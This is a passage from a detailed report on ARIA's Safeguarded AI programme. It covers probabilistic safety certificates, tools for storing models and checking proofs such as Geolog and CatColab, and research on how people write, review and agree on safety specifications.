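Such barriers often fail when chance is involved, because a long enough run of bad luck can take many systems past any boundary. The usual replacement is a non-negative supermartingale, a function V that is never below zero and whose average over the possible next states is never higher than its present value.

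If V is also at least 1 on every unsafe state, it limits the chance of ever reaching one. Imagine many runs from the same start, and freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. Because V never rises in expectation, its average over all the runs after n steps is at most its value at the start. Each frozen run contributes at least 1 to that average, and each of the others at least 0. Therefore

P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ average of V after n steps ≤ V(start).

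The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so V(start) also limits the chance of ever becoming unsafe. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) traces this rule to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner and builds on it.

V has to meet the conditions only in states the system can reach. The exact set of these states is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers use a larger set that contains it, as *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) explains.

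### One system, four certificates

Suppose a deviation x halves at each step with probability 0.9 and doubles with probability 0.1. It starts at 0.08, and 8 or more is unsafe. Take V = x/8, which equals 1 at the edge of the unsafe region. Its average after one step is

0.9 × x/16 + 0.1 × x/4 = 0.65 × x/8.

V therefore falls by 35% on average, and the chance of ever reaching 8 is at most 0.08/8, or 1%.

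With V = (x/8)², halving x divides V by four and doubling x multiplies it by four. After one step, the average of V is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625 times its old value, so this V is also valid. It starts at 0.0001, which gives a limit of 0.01%, a hundred times lower for the same system. The cube gives a limit of one in a million, but the fourth power fails because its average would rise by about 66% a step.

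In this simple case the true chance is easy to calculate. To reach 8, x must double seven more times than it halves, which happens with probability (1/9)⁷, or about one in 4.8 million. The first certificate overstates the risk almost 48,000 times, so an engineer who had only that certificate might reject a good controller.

If the model is wrong and doubling really has probability 0.4, the average of x/8 after one step is 1.1 times its old value, so V rises on average and the guarantee no longer holds. The true chance of reaching 8 is about 5.9%, nearly six times the first limit and more than 500 times the second. A certificate still exists for this system, since √(x/8) does not rise in expectation, but it only guarantees that the chance is at most 10%.

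| V | Limit on the chance of ever reaching 8 | Highest probability of doubling for which V is valid |
|---|---|---|
| √(x/8) | 10% | 41% |
| x/8 | 1% | 33% |
| (x/8)² | 0.01% | 20% |
| (x/8)³ | 0.0001% | 11% |

The certificates with the lowest limits tolerate the least error in the model. Engineers who know the probability of doubling to within one percentage point can use the cube. If they know only that it is below 30%, they have to accept a limit of 1%.

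Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, give a general way to certify a range of models at once. They treat each unknown number, such as the probability of doubling, as an extra part of the state that never changes. A proof for all states then covers all permitted values of that number. Their software can also divide the range into values for which the requirement holds, values for which it fails, and values the software can't classify.

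Mallik and Žikelić tested a prototype on random walks, and one of their examples shows why certificates need independent checking. A controller adds between 0 and 0.6 to a quantity at each step, and the quantity must not exceed 90. They give a certificate V that is supposed to work whatever the controller does. But by their own equations, the largest action makes V rise on average, so the certificate is valid for the whole range only if the controller never adds more than 0.375. The error may be a misprint.

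A monitor like the one in the 2024 plan could reveal such an error after deployment, for example if it counted 40 doublings in 100 steps when the model predicts about 10. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about monitoring certificates of this kind.

The example is easier than usual in one respect, because the deviation tends to die away. A grid has new disturbances every day, and over unlimited time it will probably leave almost any safe range. Engineers can then let V rise by a small amount c per step, which limits the chance of harm within n steps to V(start) + cn. As an invented example, suppose V starts at one in 100 million, c is one in 10 billion, and the controller acts every ten seconds. The limit is then about 2.8 in 100 million for half an hour, but about one in 3,200 for a year.

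### Proving that something eventually happens

The certificates above show that a system avoids something. Operators may also need to know that every alarm eventually gets a response, or that a system eventually settles and stays settled. Such requirements belong to a family that logicians call ω-regular specifications, which includes everything people can write in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

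In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy gave certificates to prove that such a requirement holds with probability 1. The paper's acknowledgements list funding from a research council and Oxford, but not from ARIA. Few systems that depend on chance are that reliable, so the 2025 paper, which ARIA partly funded, extends the method to requirements that hold with lower probability.

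The extension needs at least two functions. The first, V₀, is a supermartingale that limits the chance of leaving some region of states. The second, V₁, shows that the requirement holds as long as the system stays in that region. For alarms, V₁ must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step while an alarm is unanswered, and may rise by a limited amount at other times. Because V₁ can't go below zero, it can't keep falling, so a response must eventually come. If V₀ starts at 0.002, the probability that every alarm gets a response is at least 99.8%.

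Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also prove that some region gives the exact probability when there are finitely many states, and that some region comes arbitrarily close when there are infinitely many. The theorem guarantees a V₀ for that region but not a V₁, so a search can fail because no certificate of this kind exists. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the region.

Đorđe Žikelić of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and three colleagues published certificates for the same family of requirements in 2025. The two papers are next to each other in the same conference proceedings. Žikelić doesn't lead any of ARIA's theory projects, so the field would probably have reached this point without the programme.

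### How long the search takes

To find certificates automatically, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy choose polynomials with unknown coefficients and use a solver to search for values that satisfy all the conditions. One test concerns a gambler who, on each bet, wins £1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses £1. Starting with £10, the gambler has about a 67.0% chance of eventually going broke. The number of states is infinite because the gambler's winnings have no limit.

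| Degree of the polynomial | Certified range for the chance of ruin | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0% to 67.1% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 54.5% to 67.1% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 60.1% to 67.1% | 24.0 |
| 5 | 62.1% to 67.1% | 88.2 |

Degree 5 takes more than three times as long as degree 4 and raises the lower limit by only two percentage points. The upper limit is nearly exact because the solver computed it with an exponential function, which suits this problem. A formula derived by hand raises the lower limit to 67.02%. Much of the gap therefore comes from using the wrong family of functions.

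The other verification tests took between 5 and 59 seconds. In a second set of tests, the solver found a controller setting and a certificate for it together, taking under 13 seconds per test. These are useful results for systems with infinitely many states, which ordinary model checkers can't handle directly. But every requirement in the tests concerns a single number, such as the gambler's money, whereas a model of a national grid would have thousands of variables.

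### Training a neural network to be the certificate

A neural network can represent many more shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) reports that polynomial methods could not produce barriers for several of its test systems.

Researchers first train the network to meet the certificate's conditions at a sample of states, penalising it wherever, for example, V is negative or rises in expectation. This doesn't prove that the network meets the conditions at the states in between. The researchers therefore use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, to search for a state where the network breaks one of the conditions.

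If the solver finds such a state, the researchers add this counterexample to the samples and train the network again. If it proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate for the entire region, including states nobody sampled. In an example from *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), an early paper by Abate, Giacobbe and two colleagues, the network passed on the third round. But the loop may never finish, in which case the researchers don't know whether the system is unsafe or the network was a poor choice.

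Verifying even a good network with the solver can be difficult because both sides of the Lyapunov condition are zero at the resting point, which leaves no margin. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) discusses this difficulty and uses a linear approximation of the system near that point, for which a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to calculate.

Researchers can also train the controller and the certificate together. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The same method can adjust an existing controller that fails.

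The cost of checking grows for several reasons:

- **Size of the network.** In a common design, each unit is either on or off. A network with 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion, and the solver may have to consider many of them separately.
- **Number of variables.** Some methods divide the range of each variable into small intervals. With 100 intervals each, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.
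- **Chance.** Solvers can often work out the average of a polynomial over the possible next states exactly. For a network they usually need an upper estimate, which uses up some of the margin.
- **Comparison with doing nothing.** To certify the 2024 plan's limit on harm, V would have to follow two copies of the world, one with the controller and one without. This roughly doubles the number of variables.

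Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) write in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that existing ways of finding certificates still scale poorly to large or continuous systems. They also knew of no method that could learn a certificate for ω-regular requirements from data.

Their proposed solution comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Such systems often estimate the "value" of each state, which is the total reward they can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a target where it can stay, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, so the highest possible value is 100. Subtracting a state's value from 100 gives a number that falls on average as the system approaches the target, as the certificate requires. Training would therefore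 also produce a candidate certificate, which would then only have to be checked.

This was tested on a 20 × 20 grid where each move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. The test covered eight requirements, each with one policy (a rule for choosing moves) that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. The certificate was valid for all eight policies that always succeed and for none of the others. However, a grid of 400 cells is small enough to calculate the values exactly, and the existing model checker PRISM could also compute the success probabilities.

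The neural version is still future work, and precision may be a problem. One step forward reduces the certificate by about 0.94 at seven steps from the target, but by only about 0.00004 at 1,000 steps. An approximation that is off by 0.01 could easily hide such a small decrease, and the check would fail even though the policy works. Discounting delay less heavily would help, but it also makes the values harder to learn.

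### Building large certificates from small ones

Because the computation needed grows so quickly with a system's size, engineers would like to certify components separately. This is easy if the components don't affect each other, because the sum of their supermartingales is also a supermartingale. If each of ten components has at most a 0.01% chance of becoming unsafe, the chance that any of them does is at most 0.1%, even if the same storm hits all ten.

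Capucci and Myers deal with components that do affect each other. Their rules for staying within a safe set also cover some systems that involve chance, but their rules for Lyapunov functions cover only differential equations without it. The margin that the Lyapunov version needs is easiest to see with two components. Suppose each has a Lyapunov function, φ₁ or φ₂, which satisfies

rate of change of φ ≤ size of the input − φ.

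The first component feeds the second, and the input it delivers is never larger than 0.3φ₁. Adding the two inequalities gives

rate of change of (φ₁ + φ₂) ≤ size of the outside input − 0.7φ₁ − φ₂.

The sum still falls whenever there is no outside input, so it is a certificate for the pair. Capucci and Myers call the lost 0.3 the "slack" of the connection. If the input could be as large as 1.2φ₁, the term −0.7φ₁ would become +0.2φ₁ and the proof would fail. The pair would still be stable, because the second component does not affect the first. The engineers could prove this by using φ₁ + φ₂/2 instead. As with the deviation x, whether the proof succeeds depends on which certificate they try.

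In their framework, the slacks of successive connections add up. Three connections with a slack of 0.4 each have a total slack of 1.2, which uses up the whole margin even if each connection would be acceptable alone. Engineers who build a large system one connection at a time may therefore have to replace the components' certificates with better ones.

Capucci and Myers plan to extend the framework to ω-regular requirements by building on the certificates of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, and on those of Žikelić and his colleagues.

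## Software for storing models and checking proofs

Engineers can apply results such as Capucci and Myers's to a large system only if software stores the models, checks the proofs and keeps both up to date as the models change. ARIA set up the infrastructure strand to build this software for large numbers of AI agents working at once. By mid-2026 a prototype that handles small examples was publicly available, and the teams were still designing the version for large ones.

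### Why ARIA wants to replace text files

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write definitions and proofs in text files, and a kernel checks them. Teams usually share the files through Git, a version control system that compares files line by line. ARIA argues that such tools suit people but not large numbers of AI agents. It expects proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, with many agents working on the same model in parallel.

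If an agent changes the definition of a transformer in a model of the grid, Lean must recheck every file that depends on the definition. If a thousand agents each make one such change an hour and each recheck takes ten minutes (invented figures), the project needs about 167 hours of checking for every hour of work. More machines solve only part of the problem, because an agent's proof may rest on a definition that another agent has just changed.

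ARIA gives no measurements of existing proof assistants under such a load. Lean can already check independent files in parallel, so it is unclear how soon text files would become the main obstacle.

In its February 2025 call, ARIA asked for software that could handle version control, type-checking and proof-checking, with encryption and permissions built in from the start. The software had to accept several kinds of proof, including certificates from automated solvers, neural barrier certificates and Lean proofs.

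### Structured objects and meaningful merges

ARIA wants to store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects. Compilers already turn source text into such objects. For example, "demand + losses" becomes an addition that points to two variables. With equations stored this way, an agent can find every equation that uses the "losses" variable without searching for its name, and can rename the variable by changing one entry.

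Large models repeat many expressions, so the software should store each expression once. But if two agents create the same expression separately, their copies will have different identity numbers. Engineers discussed this problem at a meeting on 21 April (Obsidian Systems, 2026). The software could derive each number from the expression's content, which would take up much more space, or look for matching expressions whenever two versions merge, which would take more computation.

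For versioning, the teams can build on Git and on conflict-free replicated data types, structures whose copies end up identical whatever order the edits arrive in. Automerge, maintained by the research lab Ink & Switch, synchronises data this way. The copies can still all contain the same mistake. ARIA also wants the software to report which rule a merge would break, not just which lines differ, and to keep failed attempts as well as successful ones.

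### Two valid changes that break a plan

Suppose engineers keep a plan for restarting a grid after a blackout. At first it has two entries: the gas plant must start before the substation, and the pumping station before the control centre. The entries must never form a circle, because nothing in the circle could start.

One agent adds that the substation must start before the pumping station. This gives a valid order: gas plant, substation, pumping station, control centre. Another agent, working from the original plan, adds that the control centre must start before the gas plant. This also gives a valid order: pumping station, control centre, gas plant, substation. With both additions, no order is valid, because each of the four must start after one of the others.

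If the new lines are in different parts of the file, Git merges them without a warning. If they are in the same place, Git reports a conflict, but an agent that resolves it by keeping both lines still produces the broken plan.

A full recheck of the merged plan would find the circle. Teams can run one before they accept a merge, as many do with software tests. But rechecking a plan with a million entries because of one new line repeats a huge amount of work.

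A proof-aware database would accept the first agent's change and work out its consequences. The plan would then contain six ordered pairs, including "gas plant before control centre". When the second agent's change arrived, the database would need to look up only that pair and, on finding it, would reject the change and report the circle.

Storing every consequence can take a lot of space, because joining two chains of 1,000 items end to end adds a million ordered pairs. The engineers at the April meeting therefore also considered storing only the direct entries and searching the graph when a change arrives.

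None of these methods can determine which change to keep. The engineers want a merge to keep as much of both branches as possible without breaking a rule, but in this example they could drop either addition. The right choice may depend on something the model leaves out, such as whether the control centre has its own generator. The merge could record which entries it excluded. In general, merging could take as much work as making the original changes, though combining separate proofs about the same unchanged program should be easy.

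### Accepting only proven changes

Ordinary databases already reject some changes, such as adding a second customer with the same account number. ARIA wants to extend these checks to any rule for which an agent can supply a proof. It also wants to store certificates beside the models they certify, and to keep the counterexamples from failed attempts for use in the next search.

The teams' main attempt at this is Geolog, a language and database based on geometric logic. A rule has the form "if these facts are true, then those are too". The conclusion can contain alternatives or state that something exists, but the condition can't contain an "if–then" rule. In the restart plan, Geolog could use one rule to derive that A comes before C from the facts that A comes before B and B before C. With another rule, it would report an error if anything came before itself.

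It is less clear how Geolog should handle proofs in other logics. Dalrymple wants to describe those logics as data inside Geolog so that it can, for example, import certificates from automated solvers. Owen Lynch of the Topos Institute, a research organisation that applies category theory, would rather extend Geolog's own logic to subjects such as real numbers. According to the meeting notes, Dalrymple's approach gives up much of the speed that makes geometric logic attractive. The choice matters for a power grid because the equations for its frequency use real numbers.

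Agents also need to save unfinished work. The engineers considered accepting data that breaks a rule as long as a prominent flag marks the proof as incomplete. Users could then rely only on results that don't depend on flagged entries. Lean has a similar placeholder for incomplete proofs, called "sorry".

### Fast checking and local copies

ARIA wants checking to run in parallel and close to the data, possibly on the same machine as the AI model that writes the proofs. The engineers planned experiments with DBSP, a method that recomputes only the results affected by a change. They also suggested comparing Geolog with Soufflé, a fast engine for rules of this kind, but the teams don't appear to have published any results.

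Using a parallel database for speed may make the results less trustworthy, because a database with its own query planner is much larger than a kernel, and a bug could let it accept a false conclusion. To prevent this, the database could record which rules led to each conclusion, and a small checker could replay them. The engineers already want to store such records for some equalities, because the search for a proof that two expressions are equal may take a long time or never finish.

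Local copies would let agents keep working without waiting for the network. Ink & Switch coined the term "local-first" for software that works this way and synchronises later. Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* describes an access-control system that lets users grant and withdraw permission to synchronise, read, write or administer local-first data.

This aim is hard to reconcile with accepting only proven changes. In the restart plan, each agent's local copy correctly accepts that agent's change because it doesn't yet contain the other agent's. By the time the copies synchronise, the second agent may have based a hundred further changes on the entry that must be removed. So a proof that a change is valid in one copy doesn't show that it will remain valid after a merge. ARIA lists both aims without explaining how the software should resolve such cases.

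### The teams and what they have released

ARIA's programme page lists the theory teams but not the three to six teams that were to build the infrastructure and interfaces, so their names have to come from the organisations themselves.

Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* confirms that the lab is a funded team with 30 months of work across the programme's software. Besides Geolog, the lab is developing GAIOS, an environment in which people and language models work together on safety-critical tasks, and Clearcut, a set of collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians. It thinks the programme will probably miss some of its goals but expects to produce useful open-source components anyway. It also raised working capital as an interest-free loan through Manifund, a funding platform.

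The software company Obsidian Systems hosts a copy of the Geolog prototype and took on work at the April meeting, so it is probably a funded team too. In *An introduction to the geolog project*, Lynch (2026) describes Geolog as the work of several researchers in the programme and admits that some of its theses are "controversial".

Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026) is a public repository with files dated 26 February. According to its README, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the entire prototype. Users can define rules, enter data and derive further facts. The README lists commands for saving changes and viewing their history, but none for merging branches.

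The main demonstration in Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* uses a Petri net with places A, B and C. One step moves a token from A to B, and another turns a token from A and a token from B into one at C. To show that two tokens at A can become one at C, Geolog stores a certificate listing the steps, which move one token to B and then combine it with the token left at A. Its rules require that every step receives the tokens it needs and that the starting and final tokens match those in the problem.

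But the published rules allow two final tokens to come from the same output of the same step, so they would accept a "proof" that one token at A can become two at B. In a model of repairs, one spare transformer could become two. Adding a rule that each output can be used only once would fix this. The example in the README is correct, so running it would not reveal the problem.

Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Summary* (2026), a set of notes from March, reports that the prototype had more than 30,000 lines of code and passed all 168 of its tests, but that it had only toy examples of Petri nets and was not comparable to Lean for formal verification. The notes recommend it for research and teaching but not for production.

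| Software | Purpose | Stage by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geolog prototype | Store models and check rules | Public; works on small examples |
| New Geolog compiler and storage | Support many agents and large models | In development, with major design questions open |
| GAIOS | Let people and AI work together | Ink & Switch gave its first public update in November 2025 |
| Keyhive | Control access to shared data | Part of GAIOS |
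| Clearcut | Help mathematicians collaborate | Stated goal |
| CatColab | Build and simulate models together | Public; version 0.6 |

The teams do not appear to have published user numbers for any of this software. ARIA planned to decide after 12 months, around June 2026, whether each team should continue. It was going to judge the infrastructure teams on how well they had defined the requirements, so even a favourable decision would not show that the software works. ARIA has not announced its decisions.

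### CatColab

CatColab is the most usable of these tools, though it has a different purpose from the planned proof database. People use it to build models in shared notebooks. They can draw Petri nets, cause-and-effect diagrams, or "stock-flow" diagrams, which show how quantities such as water in a reservoir rise and fall. CatColab can derive equations from some of these models and simulate them.

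According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users can now combine models in every notation that CatColab supports by joining them at the parts they share. One example uses two copies of a model of a predator and its prey. Rabbits are the predator of grass in one copy and the prey of foxes in the other. Joining the copies at the rabbits gives a model of the food chain, and CatColab draws a diagram of how the parts fit together.

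Version 0.6 also lets users enter their own differential equations, as long as the right-hand sides are polynomials. For example, they can define sine and cosine by the equations sin′ = cos and cos′ = −sin, then import both into a larger model. They can also undo changes, return to earlier versions of a notebook, and import Petri nets from Petrinaut, another modelling tool, though the import feature is experimental.

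A new connection to the programming language Julia should eventually give CatColab more advanced simulations, but so far it supports only a proof-of-concept analysis. CatColab's published features don't include checking safety certificates or calculating with ranges of probability. A user could therefore use CatColab to simulate a simple model of a power grid, but not to prove an upper limit on the chance of a blackout.

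Topos Institute introduced CatColab in October 2024, and Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) announced accounts, permissions and a shared database six days before ARIA opened the infrastructure call, so the infrastructure strand did not pay for the tool's creation. The theory grant to Topos Research UK, for the kind of mathematics CatColab is based on, may have helped with later versions, but neither ARIA nor Topos appears to have published how much of CatColab the programme paid for.

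### A new foundation or an extension of Lean?

Lean has a large library of proven mathematics and a kernel that many people have examined. AI models can also write the language well, as the Lean proofs OpenAI published in October 2026 illustrate. A new language starts without users, a library or examples for training AI models. If the teams built better storage and version control around Lean, agents could use existing proofs from the start.

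The limited time left in the grants is another argument for Lean. In June 2026, Topos Institute's *Geometric Type Theory, Done Two Ways* was still comparing two designs for a language based on geometric logic, about 15 months before the infrastructure grants were due to end.

The argument for a new foundation is that Lean was built to check proofs, not to manage large and changing collections of data. Engineers may want to find every model that uses an old estimate of solar capacity, replace the estimate and see which guarantees no longer hold. Developers could add such functions to Lean, but its text files and line-by-line merges would make this harder. Obsidian Systems' *Projects Related to Geolog* compares the prototype with existing modelling and logic tools and finds none that combines the prototype's kind of rules with versioned storage and nested models.

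These arguments support a new database more strongly than a new proof checker. ARIA's call requires the software to work with Lean, so Geolog could store the models and handle merges while Lean checked the difficult proofs. The teams would then need a reliable translation between Geolog and Lean. If the translator left out a power line, Lean could correctly prove the safety of a grid that differed from the one in the database.

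## Studies of how people write and agree on specifications

As proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining mistakes will be in the specification and the assumptions, which people have to judge. Suppose a specification limits the chance of a national blackout to one in ten million in any half hour. A controller could provably meet that limit by cutting off power to the same small town every evening, when demand peaks, leaving it without heating.

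ARIA gave this problem to the interface and sociotechnical strands.

### Checking a specification against what people meant

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the wider research problem. Lahiri works at Microsoft Research, outside the programme, but ARIA includes his article in the reading list of its revised thesis. In his simplest example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that was repeated. A specification can state either version precisely, but only the user knows which is right.

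Experts can also misjudge a specification that looks complete. GPT-4 wrote one for a function that finds the elements shared by two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. If a hospital used this specification to check a program that compares a patient's prescriptions with their drug allergies, a program that never gave a warning would pass. The corrected version also requires the result to contain every shared element.

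Lahiri recommends two measures for finding such gaps, and engineers can estimate both before anyone writes the program. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, and an engineer can alter it to produce wrong ones:

| Result | Correct? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
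|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 5 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original rejects two of the four wrong results, so its completeness score is 50%, while the corrected version scores 100%. But the score depends on which wrong results the engineer tries. If the engineer had tried only the first two, the original would also have scored 100%.

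TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and his colleagues built, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. They also found the work less mentally demanding.

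This is encouraging, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems whose answers a developer can work out by hand. Limits on probability are harder to judge from examples. One simulated evening without a blackout doesn't show whether the chance of a blackout per half hour is one in ten million or one in a million. An interface could help by converting these figures to one blackout about every 570 years and one about every 57 years.

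Lahiri also lists seven open problems, several of which affect ARIA's plans directly. Most software work changes existing programs, so a specification has to state what should stay the same as well as what should change. Researchers also need a way to rank the questions they put to users, because asking about every ambiguity in a large system would take too long.

### The interface strand

ARIA sets out six tasks for this strand. The grid examples are illustrations.

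| Task | What the interface should help people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoring | Write models and specifications with AI, in words, diagrams or mathematics | An engineer's sketch of a substation becomes a set of equations |
| Elicitation | Express goals and knowledge they have never written down | An operator explains which hospitals have no generator |
| Auditing | Find edge cases and hidden assumptions | A reviewer sees that one town loses power every evening |
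| Oversight | Follow work that moves much faster than they do | The team sees the day's most important changes first |
| Iteration | Revise models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more | Engineers update the model after a solar farm opens |
| Runtime monitoring | Notice when observations no longer fit the model | An operator sees a transformer heating up too fast |

Oversight depends heavily on which decisions people review. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 decisions about a model in a day, ten of them are wrong, and the team can review 50. If the team picks at random, it will see a wrong decision about once every two days. If software picks the 50 and includes five of the wrong decisions, the team could catch those, but the other five would go unreviewed every day.

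Reviewers can also look at a mistake and miss it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who checks an AI system's answers and sometimes makes mistakes. The model doesn't assume that repeated checks are independent. If they were, a reviewer who misses a flaw 20% of the time would miss it in all three checks only 0.8% of the time. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a hospital lacks a generator will probably overlook the danger all three times.

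The start-up HASH is one of the interface teams. It also has an industrial project on medicine supply chains, for which it interviewed more than 80 professionals. Ink & Switch is probably another interface team, because its work lasts 30 months, the length ARIA set for interface projects, while infrastructure projects last 27. Its GAIOS environment for people and language models would also fit with the interface work.

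HASH calls its interface UHURA, after the translator in Star Trek. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview from June, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, says the hard part is choosing how much detail to show. A supply chain that looks like 10 steps may have 50 steps, 20 branches and several procedures for handling problems. A manager may want to see only the 10 steps, but if the interface hides the branch for a shipment that gets too warm, the people approving the specification won't notice if it doesn't cover that case.

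HASH also found that much of the important knowledge is only in people's heads. Its chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said that even people within the programme could talk for some time before finding out that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". These are useful observations from people doing the work, but the interview includes no user trial of UHURA, so they can't show whether the interface solves these problems.

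At the 12-month review, each interface team was to show that it could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. The final judgement was to come from reviews by other funded teams. Such reviews can show whether the tools are useful to mathematicians and programmers, but they are weaker evidence that a grid operator or a patients' group could find a fault in a specification.

A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a specification, give half the participants the new interface and half an ordinary document, and compare how many errors each group finds. The participants should include people without mathematical training, since ARIA originally wanted such people to be able to use the tools.

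### The sociotechnical strand

ARIA planned projects of up to 18 months, starting in March 2025. ARIA names six teams:

| Project | Lead | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating safety preferences | Markus Brill | University of Warwick |
| Deliberative AI specifications and infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya | AI & Democracy Foundation |
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI |
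| AI-enabled governance of research organisations | Alex Petropoulos | Centre for Future Generations |
| Better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Privacy-preserving safety verification | Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang | University of Birmingham; CISPA Helmholtz Center |

In a deliberation, unlike an opinion poll, participants learn about the question before they answer it. For an electricity grid, organisers might select 100 people who resemble the population, let them question engineers and people who depend on medical equipment, and then ask them to agree on a limit for blackouts. Researchers can survey the participants before and after to see whether the discussion changed their minds. They can't be sure that the whole country would reach the same view, because even a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about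 ten percentage points, and people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline.

ARIA was also interested in finding out a society's "risk curve", a tool engineers already use in nuclear energy and aviation. The curve limits how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people may happen. For instance, it might allow one accident every 1,000 years that kills at least one person, but only one every million years that kills at least 100. The larger accident must be 1,000 times rarer, although it kills only 100 times as many people. ARIA's 2024 formula for harm can't represent this, because it counts an accident the same whether it harms one person or 1,000.

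Law-following AI is the idea that an AI agent should obey the law even if its user tells it not to. A formal specification would express the law as limits on what the agent may do. This is fairly simple for a rule such as a maximum voltage, but much harder for a duty to take "reasonable care", because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances and a court may have to decide. A proof could show that the agent follows one interpretation of such a duty, but not that a judge would agree with that interpretation.

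The governance project deals with organisations rather than specifications. ARIA wanted this kind of work to produce decision procedures that an organisation could adopt in its bylaws, especially for releasing dangerous technology. The intended first user was the non-profit in the cancelled machine-learning strand, but the procedures could still suit other research organisations.

The project on formal models of society is partly meant to build a research field, so its effects may be hard to measure within 18 months. The strand's second phase was to have £1m and a call for proposals around late 2026, but in November ARIA listed only the cybersecurity call as open.

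### Two ways to combine three views of risk

Even people who fully understand a specification may disagree about how much risk it should allow. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, part of Brill's project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to turn individual consent into collective consent. Each person reports which options they accept and how they rank all the options. A rule then uses these reports to produce a list of permitted options, and somebody else chooses from the list. One of their examples is deciding what the operator of an automated energy grid may let the system do without human approval.

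As an invented case, suppose 100 people consider three limits on the yearly chance of a blackout.

| Group | People | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that want cheap power | 60 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Households | 25 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Patients with medical equipment at home | 15 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Total who accept | | 60 | 85 | 100 |

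Majority rule permits every option that at least half the people accept, so all three pass. If higher risk is cheaper, an operator who wants to save money will choose the 1 in 100 risk.

Dong and colleagues also define a rule that protects minorities, the "disapproval veto core". Under this rule, a group that makes up a share s of the people can block an option if every member rejects it and the options they all prefer to it make up more than 1 − s of the list.

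The households and patients make up 40% of the people, so they can block a risk of 1 in 100 if they prefer more than 60% of the options to it. They prefer both of the others, which is two-thirds of the options, so they block it. The patients alone make up 15%, so to block 1 in 1,000 they would need to prefer more than 85% of the options to it. They prefer just one of the three, so they can't block it. The operator's cheapest remaining choice is therefore 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the risk that majority rule would allow.

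A third principle in the paper would lead to an even stricter specification. It excludes any option that some people reject if there is another that everyone accepts. Only the risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would remain, though it might also be the most expensive. The three groups' opinions don't change from one rule to the next, so the choice of rule alone changes the permitted risk by a factor of 100.

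An advantage of the veto rule is that people can trace each exclusion to a particular group. For example, 1 in 100 is forbidden because 40 people rejected it and preferred both alternatives. But the result also depends on which options are listed. If somebody adds a limit of 1 in 10, which everyone rejects and ranks last, the households and patients prefer only two of the four options to 1 in 100. That 50% is less than they need to veto it, so 1 in 100 becomes permitted.

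Majority rule doesn't have this problem. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules with a fixed threshold of support judge each option independently of the others and meet three basic conditions of fairness and consistency. A minority veto of this kind therefore has to depend on what people think of the other options. Anyone who uses the veto rule for a safety specification will need a fair procedure for drawing up the list of options.

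Dong and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many other people support the option. They tested their rules on five datasets about elections, the ethics of AI and moral decisions. Rules that can violate a principle in theory did violate it in these data. The differences between the rules therefore matter for real opinions, but the tests do not show how people would divide over blackout limits or whether they would consider the outcome legitimate. The method also needs everyone's full ranking, whereas ARIA wanted methods that work with incomplete information about people's preferences.

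### Proofs that others can check without seeing everything

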